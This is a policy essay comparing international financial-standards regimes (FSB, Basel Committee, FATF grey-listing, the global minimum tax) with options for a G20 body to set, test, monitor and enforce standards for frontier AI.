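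In 2011, G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's standards for dealing with failing banks. Fifteen years later, in October 2026, an FSB peer review found that fewer than half of jurisdictions had emergency funding for such banks that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. Without the review, few outsiders would have known about the gap.

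The fullest account of the board's record is the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), for which a group led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, examined 15 years of reforms. Members had done best on what they agreed soon after the crisis. For example, they had almost finished reforming the market in privately negotiated derivatives, but adoption of newer recommendations on investment funds and crypto-assets was patchy. Quarles's group suggested that governments had been more motivated when the crisis was recent. Older reforms have also had more time, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some recommendations were still far behind a decade after the FSB completed them.

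Some of the progress is also only self-reported. By 2022, every member said it had set up a framework for overseeing risks to the financial system as a whole, but the reviewers noted that they had not looked into these claims further. A body that monitors AI standards would also be tempted to accept a ministry's word, because checking takes many more staff than collecting questionnaires.

A country can also complete every step on a list without achieving much. In 2020, the G20 asked the FSB for a plan to make payments between countries cheaper, faster and more transparent. Officials reached notable policy milestones, but people who send money abroad have seen little improvement and the 2027 targets will probably be missed, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. In a speech, *Multilateralism Utopia and the Financial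 Stability Board* (2026), the FSB's secretary general said that 29 jurisdictions had agreed by July 2026 to draw up their own action plans. In November, the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) reported that progress still depended on what national authorities and companies did next.

A permanent staff cannot overrule a large member either. The FSB published a new plan on climate-related financial risks in July 2025 but paused further policy work on those risks because the United States had pulled back, according to a news report carried by the radio station 106.5 The Buzz. The secretary general described the board's recent experience as a change in consensus, not a collapse of cooperation, which is diplomatic but fairly accurate. The board kept working on payments, crypto-assets and AI, which the American government was willing to discuss.

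### How bank capital rules became law

The central bank governors of about ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid. Its best-known rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors are in danger. If one country lets its banks hold only 4, they can lend more cheaply than foreign rivals, so each country is tempted to be a little laxer than the rest. But banks with less capital will also fail sooner, and may cause some of those rivals to fail too.

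The first Basel accord, in 1988, grew out of a common capital standard that American and British regulators agreed on in January 1987. Other countries had reason to fear that the two would apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to do business in New York or London. Japan and the rest of the Basel Committee then negotiated a version they could accept. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, though most had no part in writing it. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted the accord largely to burden Japanese competitors. If so, the standard spread partly because it suited a powerful state. A government that proposes AI standards may also have other motives, even if it says its only concern is safety.

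The Basel Committee's texts have no legal force of their own. The supervisors who negotiate them make them law by writing them into domestic rules, often using powers their legislatures gave them long ago. Since 2012 the committee has checked whether members do this. It records whether each member has published a draft rule, published a final one and brought it into force. Assessors then compare the domestic rule with the Basel minimum, judge how much any differences matter, and publish a grade on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

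In 2014, the assessors gave the European Union's capital rules the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had exempted banks' derivatives deals with many corporate customers from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, and the committee could take no further step.

Large members have also been the most important laggards on the last part of the Basel III package, which the committee completed in 2017 and wanted in force by January 2023. The FSB reviewers reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had implemented it by September 2025. American regulators had published a proposal in 2023 that failed to win public acceptance, and they had no new date. Britain had settled on the start of 2027. Britain and the EU had both written their rules on trading risks but postponed them. The Bank of England explained its delay partly by the need to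 see what the United States would do, which is consistent with a state being willing to be strict only if its main competitor is too.

G20 leaders and ministers mentioned Basel III 27 times in their communiqués between 2009 and 2024, welcoming its progress and urging members to adopt it fully and on time. Even so, the reviewers project that complete implementation will come nearly 20 years after the work began.

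Still, the partial result was worth having. Most FSB members have adopted much of the 2010 package, even if late. The reviewers also credit the newer reforms already in place with preventing a worse banking crisis in 2023, although they rely on the Basel Committee's own assessment. But a country can get a high grade and still leave some banks outside a rule. American regulators had exempted Silicon Valley Bank, which failed that year, from their version of the Basel rule on holding easily sold assets. This broke no promise, because the committee wrote its standards for internationally active banks. A G20 standard for frontier AI could leave a similar gap if the threshold for "frontier" were badly chosen.

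### Grey-listing and the market's help

G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their 1989 summit in Paris to fight the laundering of drug money. The task force published 40 recommendations the next year and has revised them several times. Under these, countries should make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and set up an office to receive the reports. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

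In a mutual evaluation, a country first submits its laws and evidence of how it applies them. Assessors from other governments and international bodies then visit, interview officials and bankers, and draft a report that the full membership debates and adopts. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, it may join the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Countries on this list have serious gaps and have promised to close them by agreed dates, according to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study. A separate blacklist, which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar for years, is for countries that the FATF considers a danger to the financial system.

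Grey-listing carries no official sanctions. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (Julia Morse, 2022) argues that banks and investors do the enforcing. They take the listing as a sign of risk, so they ask more questions, charge more or go elsewhere, and the government changes its laws to get off the list. In earlier work, Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster than unlisted ones.

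Economists disagree about how strongly markets react. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That would be a severe penalty for a measure that is formally only an entry on a list. A later Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, this would be a serious but not catastrophic fall of $325 million to $650 million per quarter.

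The list's effect is hard to isolate because countries with weak controls on dirty money often have other problems that put investors off, and a simple comparison would attribute the damage from all of them to the list. The Inter-American researchers looked instead for a sudden change when the list was published, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. But *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* points out that companies may react during the evaluation, before the listing is official, in which case this method would understate the effect.

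The fear of being listed may matter as much as the listing. The La Trobe researchers noted that businesses and civil society groups have used stories about economic damage to push governments to comply. Governments may therefore pass laws to avoid a cost that nobody has measured well. The grey list has included G20 members, such as Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

In a 2022 report on its own standards, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were much worse at using them, for instance to find out who really owns a company. Countries had learned what the assessors looked for, and the FATF had already tried to correct this in 2013 by adding ratings for effectiveness. These depend on, for example, whether prosecutors bring cases, so they are much harder to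 satisfy with a well-drafted statute.

The standards have also done harm. Some banks stopped serving charities, money-transfer firms and entire small countries because checking these customers cost more than the banks earned from them. Some governments cited the rule on protecting charities from terrorists when restricting groups that criticised them. The FATF began studying these effects in 2021, and in 2024 it changed its criteria so that the poorest countries would rarely face listing unless they posed a significant risk.

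Rich countries have faced less pressure to comply. In 2016, the assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet it has never been on the grey list. Listing depends on the whole evaluation, and the United States did well in other parts, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But the threat of listing would have been weak anyway, because investors would hardly abandon the world's largest capital market over it.

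### A tax that penalises countries for staying out

The global minimum tax shows that an agreement can be designed to make refusing to join unattractive. G20 finance ministers and the OECD led the negotiations, and 136 countries and territories agreed in October 2021 that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate.

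Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the company owes another €10 million to reach the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect that money itself by introducing a top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it. If neither country had adopted the rules, other countries where the company operates could collect the money under a backstop. The low-tax country can therefore no longer attract the company with its 5% rate, and if it refuses to join, another country can collect the €10 million.

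Under the global minimum tax, if one country taxes a multinational's profits too lightly, others can collect the difference. This backstop needs no international court to enforce it, only enough adopters to make it believable. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia put the rules into law, and countries that had long attracted companies with low taxes, such as Ireland and the United Arab Emirates, introduced top-up taxes of their own.

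The mechanism did not work on the United States. The Biden administration helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never adopted it, and in January 2025 Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. In June, the other G7 members agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the parts of the system that foreign governments apply to a multinational's worldwide profits, and Republicans dropped the retaliatory tax from the bill. About 147 countries and territories accepted a detailed version of the exemption in January 2026.

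The accommodation was only partial. American companies still owe the top-up taxes of the countries where they earn their profits, and the United States has its own, differently designed minimum tax on foreign earnings. But low-tax countries now have less reason to keep a top-up tax on American companies, since other adopters can't collect the money if they don't. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes a coalition could impose an AI standard on a reluctant United States, because the tax coalition gave way within months even though it included most large economies and had already written its penalty into law.

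### What does a compliance score measure?

These four cases might be exceptions. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tried since 2008 to measure how often G20 members keep their promises in general. It contributes to summit volumes such as the Global Governance Project's *G20 South Africa* (2025), which combines expert commentary with compliance tracking.

A leaders' declaration can contain more than a hundred commitments. The researchers usually select about twenty and look for evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit. For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers average the scores and convert the average into a percentage, where −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. If 12 of 20 members comply fully, 6 partly and 2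 not at all, the average is 0.5 and the published score is 75%.

The G20's average compliance score has been roughly 70%, on a scale where the G20 would score 50% if every member did only part of what it promised. The method gives a promise to "support" something the same weight as a promise to change a law. It also cannot show that a government acted because of the G20, since a ministry that had already planned a programme gets full marks for carrying it out.

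A high compliance score can reflect an easy promise, which is a known weakness of compliance data. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that states keep most of their agreements because most agreements require little that they would not have done anyway. The G20's AI commitments are especially open to this objection. A government could keep a promise to promote trustworthy AI by funding a research centre or publishing a strategy, and nearly every G20 member was doing both. Burnham would learn much less from a score of 90% on that promise than from a score of 50% on a promise to report serious incidents within 24 hours.

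The G20's promise on fossil fuel subsidies is a better warning. In 2009, the leaders who had just created the FSB agreed in Pittsburgh to phase out "inefficient" subsidies over the medium term. Several members later volunteered for peer reviews, and China and the United States reviewed each other in 2016. But each member could decide which of its own subsidies were inefficient, and Britain maintained that it had none. The subsidies continued while the pledge remained in place. Peer review achieved little because the reviewers had no common definition to apply and countries that kept paying subsidies faced no consequences.

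### What the successes had in common

| Arrangement | Who checks | What a laggard risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | Other members, with a permanent secretariat | A critical published review | Adoption slows as the crisis recedes |
| Basel Committee | Assessors who compare domestic rules with the standard | A poor grade, and doubts about its banks | Large members delay or dilute |
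| Financial Action Task Force | Assessors from other governments and international bodies | Grey-listing and lost investment | Laws that go unused, and harm to poor countries |
| Minimum tax | Tax authorities | Other countries collect the revenue | The United States won an exemption |
| Fossil fuel subsidy pledge | Volunteers reviewing each other | Almost nothing | No common definition |

The consequences of falling behind on a standard explain much of the difference between the rows. The body that wrote the standard never imposed them itself. Investors react to the list that the FATF publishes, and national tax offices apply the rule that the tax negotiators wrote. So the G20's inability to fine anyone matters less than it seems, provided that somebody else has both a reason and the means to act on what the G20 publishes.

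Someone also has to be able to tell who is lagging. Two assessors would usually agree on whether a country has adopted a 15% tax rate, a capital ratio or a law against money laundering. The word "inefficient" and most of the language in Burnham's first guardrail are too vague for assessors to agree that reliably.

The choice of negotiators also mattered. Central bankers and supervisors write the Basel rules and can often put them into effect at home without a new law. They also keep meeting for years, so an official who breaks a promise has to face the same colleagues again. A prime minister at a summit can promise more, but then has to persuade ministries, a legislature and perhaps a successor.

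Most of these arrangements started with a few countries. Two countries agreed on the core of the first Basel accord, the G7 founded the FATF, and more countries joined once the rules existed. Starting with a small group makes the first agreement easier to reach. But countries that join later may reasonably resent rules they didn't write, especially when most of the penalties fall on them, as with money laundering.

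### How far does 2008 resemble AI?

Burnham wants to repeat for AI what the G20 did in 2008. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (The Week, 2026) quotes Robert Booth of The Guardian, who compared Burnham's ambition with "Gordon Brown trying to fix the 2008 global financial crisis".

One difference is that in 2008 the disaster had already happened. By the London summit, governments had rescued banks with public money, unemployment was rising and leaders already knew that banks could bring down an economy. Burnham is asking for AI standards before any such disaster. Five think tanks that assessed two decades of the G20 found it good at responding to crises but less good at fixing underlying problems, according to LabourList's *As the G20 falters, Britain can lead* (2025). The attacks on Hugging Face and Britain's work and pensions ministry alarmed people, but they did far less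 damage than the financial crisis.

This seriously weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it. The Basel Committee followed the failure of one medium-sized German bank, and the FATF followed a slow rise in drug money rather than a single crash. A limited accident that frightens the right officials may be enough to start technical work, but probably not enough to make leaders accept large costs.

Finance also had national supervisors who could demand a bank's records, send in examiners and, if necessary, close the bank. The FSB's task was to coordinate these existing authorities. Very few countries have anything comparable for AI. AISI cannot close a company down. The American centre that tests frontier models gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller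 of the Currency, one of several American bank supervisors, spends more than $1 billion a year.

The FATF is a more encouraging comparison. In 1989, few countries had a law against money laundering or an office that received reports of suspicious transactions. The FATF's standards called for both, and most governments created them. An AI agreement could similarly lead governments to set up offices that receive incident reports.

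Measurement is a harder problem. Regulators in 2009 had decades of banks' financial accounts and could calculate how much capital a bank would have needed to survive the crisis. Yet their measures had failed badly. In the summer of 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, announced a higher dividend after regulators let it use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. Within weeks, its customers were queuing in the street to withdraw their savings. The bank had enough capital on paper but depended on short-term borrowing that had dried up. AI officials have much less data than those regulators had, and they should expect to rely on the wrong measures too.

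Leading AI developers are also concentrated in fewer countries than large banks are. Each year the FSB names about 29 banks whose failure could threaten the world's financial system, and they are based in about ten countries. Most governments in the bank negotiations could therefore offer to restrain large banks of their own and gain from restraints on foreign ones. Most G20 members have no leading frontier AI developer, so they would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a rule on training runs, and their agreement would restrain almost nobody. However, Britain and the United States were enough to start the first Basel accord, so a deal is simpler when few countries matter, provided those few want one.

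In a July speech, the FSB's secretary general gave another reason why cooperation has survived in finance. He argued that market participants constantly look for the weakest rules, so risk moves to wherever standards are lowest, and an open economy can't keep it out by acting alone. Part of this applies to AI, since a flaw in a model trained in California can harm a hospital in Brazil. But the Brazilian government has less control over foreign models than over foreign banks. It can refuse to let a bank open a branch until it shows its accounts, while a model's weights can be stolen or downloaded without permission. Brazil therefore needs common standards at least as much in AI, but has fewer ways to insist on them.

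The slow pace of such standards may be their worst mismatch with AI. If an AI standard took as long as Basel III, work that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would take full effect around 2043, yet developers now release new models every few months. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, Quarles's group completed its review in October 2026 and blamed slow implementation mainly on national differences in law, market structure and political capacity. The group also said that the FSB had not always taken enough account of these differences.

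For newly emerging risks, the group advised starting with high-level principles and adding detailed requirements as understanding improves. Applying this advice to AI as a whole would favour something like Burnham's four guardrails for 2027. But it suits the behaviour of advanced models better than it suits drills, logs and incident reports, which are ready for detailed rules now.

Guidance can be produced faster than law. In 2026 the FSB drafted non-binding practices for how banks and other financial companies use AI, consulted on them and revised them by mid-October. According to Portfolio, the FSB dropped a suggestion that companies treat AI as "synthetic employees", because AI agents do not think as people do and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. Under the revised practices, companies should instead define in advance when an agent needs a person's approval. The practices cover companies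 that use AI, not the developers that train it, but finance officials from the United States, China and 22 other jurisdictions sit on the FSB.

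## What could a standing body do?

The FSB finished its AI practices for financial companies about four months after publishing a draft in June 2026, because it already had staff, members and a procedure. Michelle Bowman, the American central banker who chairs the responsible FSB committee, described the text as a "US G20 deliverable" and said members had worked to an accelerated timetable, CFOtech UK reported. The G20 has no similar body for the companies that develop frontier AI.

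A standing body could do as little as keep an agreed text up to date, or as much as publish a list of countries whose AI other members refuse to import. The larger jobs change governments' incentives more but require more staff and more law. The staff numbers below are rough estimates.

| Job | Who decides | Legal basis | Staff | Whose incentives it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Members, by consensus | A leaders' declaration and an agreement with a host | 10 to 20 | Later G20 hosts, who could not quietly drop the subject |
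| Technical committee | Experts whom members appoint | Terms of reference from leaders or ministers | A few more, plus experts on loan | Governments that lack the expertise to write their own rules |
| Common tests with mutual recognition | National institutes, under shared rules | Agreements among institutes, and national law where tests are compulsory | A few dozen, plus the institutes | States whose developers want to sell abroad |
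| Incident channel | Each government, for its own reports | A confidentiality agreement, and national powers to collect reports | About 10 | States that fear surprises from foreign models |
| Peer review | The other members | The reviewed member's consent | 20 to 50, plus visiting assessors | Governments that have let a promise slip |
| Public list with trade consequences | Members, without the listed country's veto | National trade and procurement laws | 50 or more | States that export AI or import chips |

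*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides such jobs among four possible institutions. A commission would help scientists agree on the risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. A governance organisation would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would spread access to advanced AI, and a research project would pool scientists and computing power for safety work. Nearly all the jobs in the table would be the governance organisation's work.

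### Keeping a standard current

A secretariat could keep work on AI going when leaders lose interest, though it couldn't make them care. An earlier G7 presidency produced the Hiroshima code, but G7 leaders hardly discussed the governance of leading models when they met in Canada in June 2025, as Shamir and Khullar noted. The code survived partly because the OECD's permanent staff kept collecting companies' reports on how they apply it. A G20 secretariat could likewise collect members' reports and put the next review on the new host's calendar, so that a host who wanted to ignore the review would have to do so openly.

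Standards for frontier AI also go out of date before leaders next meet. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) gave 10²⁴ calculations in training as an example of a threshold above which a model would need a licence. They expected regulators to adjust the figure, and many models that are not considered frontier now exceed it. Leaders could therefore agree on a duty, such as licensing, and let a technical committee set and update the numbers.

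The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that can't comply has to tell the others how its rules differ. ICAO's procedure is based on a treaty, but G20 members could promise to follow a similar one without a treaty, which would be much quicker than working by consensus.

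Companies would probably have the most influence in this committee, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for a developer. Even the academic proposals were written partly by company employees. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, including three who worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* had two who worked at Microsoft. This doesn't discredit either paper, but a committee that drew on the same small group could easily choose thresholds that suited its members' employers.

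If the committee excluded companies, it would know too little about how they work. It could instead let their staff give evidence but not vote, and publish that evidence along with the reasons for its decisions. Trager and colleagues also point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber. Its assembly gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups, so timber companies can't outvote everyone else.

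Companies can also gain influence before a committee meets. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This work is necessary, but whoever writes the criteria largely decides what it takes to pass. A G20 committee should examine such criteria line by line before relying on them.

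### Tests that other countries accept

Under mutual recognition, a test or certificate from one country counts in another. For example, if the American testing centre measured a model's hacking ability by an agreed method, regulators in Britain, India and Brazil would accept the result instead of running the test again. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, already has such a system. Trager and colleagues write that its testing bodies review one another's work and that countries may not repeat a test. This stops a government from using extra tests to harass a foreign company.

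Even rival countries can recognise each other's certificates. China's civil aviation law accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the requirements for getting it at least match ICAO's minimum. This is harder for AI because a developer can change a model a week after the test. A certificate would have to name the exact version tested and lapse after any substantial change.

Developers would be tempted to take their models to the most lenient institute, since every other member would have to accept its results. The standing body's main job would therefore be to check the institutes and withdraw recognition from any that did poor work. A few dozen specialists could do this. If the body tested the models itself, it would need hundreds and would duplicate the institutes' work.

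Britain and Canada have started on a smaller scale. When they renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of security practices and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

States with frontier developers would gain the most, because their companies could sell in every member country after one test. A state without a testing institute would also gain, since it could use results it couldn't afford to produce. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could also monitor companies directly for states that want this. States that can't repeat a test have to trust the tester, so they should have a say in choosing the methods and be able to send scientists to join the testing teams.

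Certification may also protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A single test accepted everywhere and fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this disadvantage. The most important protection is a high threshold, because small companies would not need to certify models that fall below it.

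### A channel for warnings

The United States and China have tried to set up a warning system without a standing body. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026. It was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This could delay a warning if an official is asleep, travelling or reluctant to pass on bad news during trade talks.

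A standing channel would replace these personal contacts with a duty desk. A developer would report to its own government, which would send a short notice to the desk, and the desk would pass it to every member. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people, so the channel would be cheap.

Each government would still decide what to send, and might hold back a warning about one of its own companies. Members could make honest reporting less risky by agreeing not to publish a notice without the sender's consent and not to use it to penalise the sender.

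Allies will probably always tell each other more than they tell the whole G20. Britain and Canada, for instance, plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The G20 channel could carry only what every country needs to protect itself, such as the type of attack and the software at risk.

### Reviewing members and listing the laggards

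Burnham's 2008 model suggests an AI counterpart to the FSB, with a permanent staff and regular reviews. It would bring together the ministries, security agencies and testing institutes responsible for frontier AI. Its main job would be peer review. Reviewers might check whether a government's office for incident reports exists and answers calls at night. A government could ignore a critical review, but if it meant to keep its promise, the responsible ministry could use the review to make a good case for more money.

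Trager and colleagues go much further, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by adopting minimum standards and showing that it can enforce them. Members would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

National regulators would deal directly with the companies, partly to protect trade secrets. Trager and colleagues worry that states with weaker AI industries might use an international body to learn such secrets, as some states apparently used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

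The organisation would not need treaty powers, because each member would impose the ban through its own law. In the strongest version of the proposal, passing that law is a condition of getting a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker would then be the default, whereas governments usually have to make an effort to do it and are tempted to leave that to others. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a key member left.

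Members would also struggle to decide what counts as an import of AI. Engineers may have used an uncertified model to design part of a car, and a ban on everything made with the help of AI would soon cover much of world trade. Members would probably have to limit the ban to the models themselves and to services that run on them. Even then, people could download a model's weights across a border without customs officers noticing.

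A list of laggards needs its own voting rule. If listing required full consensus, any member could block its own listing. Members could exclude the country under discussion from the vote, but two allies could still protect each other. A two-thirds vote would prevent that, though a large state might refuse to join a body that could outvote it. The threat of listing would also have little effect on a state with a large home market and its own supply of chips.

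Poor countries would need some protection, given what happened with money laundering rules. A government with no frontier developers or large data centres shouldn't have to build a full AI regulator just to stay off the list. The body could list only countries where companies train or host frontier models, and would then need far fewer reviews.

### Hassabis's standards body

Leaders of AI companies have also proposed standards bodies. At their lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, Demis Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Donald Trump attended and that he and his officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards.

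Hassabis set out the details in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His proposed body is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever country it came from.

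Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, so the tests have to keep changing. The body would update them perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train for them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Companies could capture this body more easily than any of the others, because most of its money would probably come from them. When Hassabis published the proposal, he ran one of the companies the body would oversee. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which would help. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate would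 probably help more, because a company could not threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

The body would also need a legal basis to cover companies that don't volunteer. FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because US federal law requires them to join a self-regulatory body of its kind. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an AI equivalent under the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. It has long experience of supervising such bodies but not of testing AI models.

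Other company leaders wanted different powers. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an international forum that would set standards and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow them, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. That access would give states without developers a clearer reason to join. However, Ho and colleagues warn that wider access to the most powerful general-purpose systems could also spread dangerous abilities.

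Under Hassabis's plan, Brazil would benefit from the American tests but have no vote on them. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* found only access to the American market as a reason in the proposal for foreign companies to submit to American approval. Mutual recognition could make the arrangement fairer. Other countries would accept the American body's results if it let their experts review its methods and accepted their institutes' results in return.

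Brookings advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable, because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". That is slightly overstated, since voluntary standards can work when buyers care about them, and certified timber, for example, can sell for a higher price. But a customer who wants a capable model has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from it, so frontier AI needs enforcement more than timber does.

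Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, including smaller companies' access to computing power. This would address the fear that safety rules protect the largest developers. But it would also draw a safety body into commercial disputes and give governments many more reasons to object. Competition authorities could deal with competition issues separately.

### From a draft to a working rule

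Suppose the G20 wanted every developer to have a separate team try to break out of the developer's test environment before each high-risk run. Experts from several members could develop a common text from one of the technical standards that AISI has promised to propose. The work could stall immediately if a government objected to the committee itself, as the United States might because it opposes new AI oversight bodies. In that case, national institutes could draft the text without a formal committee, but they would still have to agree on which runs are high-risk, and developers would want a narrow definition.

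Public consultation can be short. The Financial Stability Board (2026) gave people until 22 July to comment on its June draft. On a similar timetable, a draft published in April 2027 could be ready for ministers in August and for leaders in Manchester in November.

At the summit, one member could block the text. Negotiators would perhaps be more likely to save it by weakening the verb, so that leaders "took note of" the standard instead of endorsing it. Ideally, the leaders would endorse the duty to test and leave the method to the experts, so that improvements to the method would not have to wait for another summit.

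National adoption would probably cause the longest delay, judging by Basel III. Britain might pass a law, while the American government might only put the requirement into its own contracts. A country without frontier developers might ask foreign companies for proof that they had run the test, or do nothing. All of them could claim to have adopted the standard, though the effects would be very different.

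A review could follow in late 2029, two years after the summit. It might stall if a government refused to share records on security grounds. If the committee had not kept the test method up to date, the reviewers might also find a country fully complying with a test that was too easy for the latest models. Before the review, most of the benefit would come from developers that had adopted the draft voluntarily.

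### Where to put it and whom to admit

The OECD could house a secretariat quickly because it already has offices, a payroll and staff who work on AI. China and India aren't members, but this need not rule it out, because the OECD also houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force, which both countries have joined. But the OECD has no laboratories for testing frontier models, and some governments would still see it as a club of rich countries.

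A new body could choose its own members and voting rules. Trager and colleagues consider a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit and a partnership between governments and private organisations. Private bodies tend to move faster, but government-run ones have more legitimacy. Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit. After the Manchester summit, that would mean by late May 2028. The organisation would then still need money, offices and staff.

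A rotating group of national institutes could start soonest, since it would need no new organisation and its members already test models. But each institute would run the work for a year and then hand it on, which is a problem the G20 already has. Institutes also follow their governments' priorities. Both the British and the American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. A better arrangement might be a small permanent secretariat at the OECD, with the institutes doing the technical work.

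Proposals for membership vary, even within one company. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of a global body that might include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that after the June lunch he described a forum for democratic countries. A source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) said Amodei told the leaders at the lunch that cooperation on access to frontier models and on the chip trade should exclude China. China has called for an organisation open to every country.

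Ho and colleagues expect a small group of like-minded states to decide faster but find it harder to bring in others later. An AI body could partly solve this problem by consulting non-members while its membership is still small. The Financial Stability Board does this, consulting about 70 non-member jurisdictions through six regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

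Powerful states may insist on extra influence as a condition of joining. Trager and colleagues list several ways to provide it, including weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries that its previous board judged most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could reserve seats for the states with frontier developers and let the other members elect the rest. It could then decide on technical updates by majority vote and require consensus only for new duties, so that no single government could keep an outdated test in force.

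## How could anyone check that the standards are kept?

Someone has to check both whether a developer follows the standard and whether its government makes it do so. Suppose developers must report serious incidents within 24 hours. To check a developer, someone has to compare its internal logs with the reports it sent. To check a government, other G20 members need to know whether it made reporting compulsory, whether anyone reads the reports, and what happens when a company reports late.

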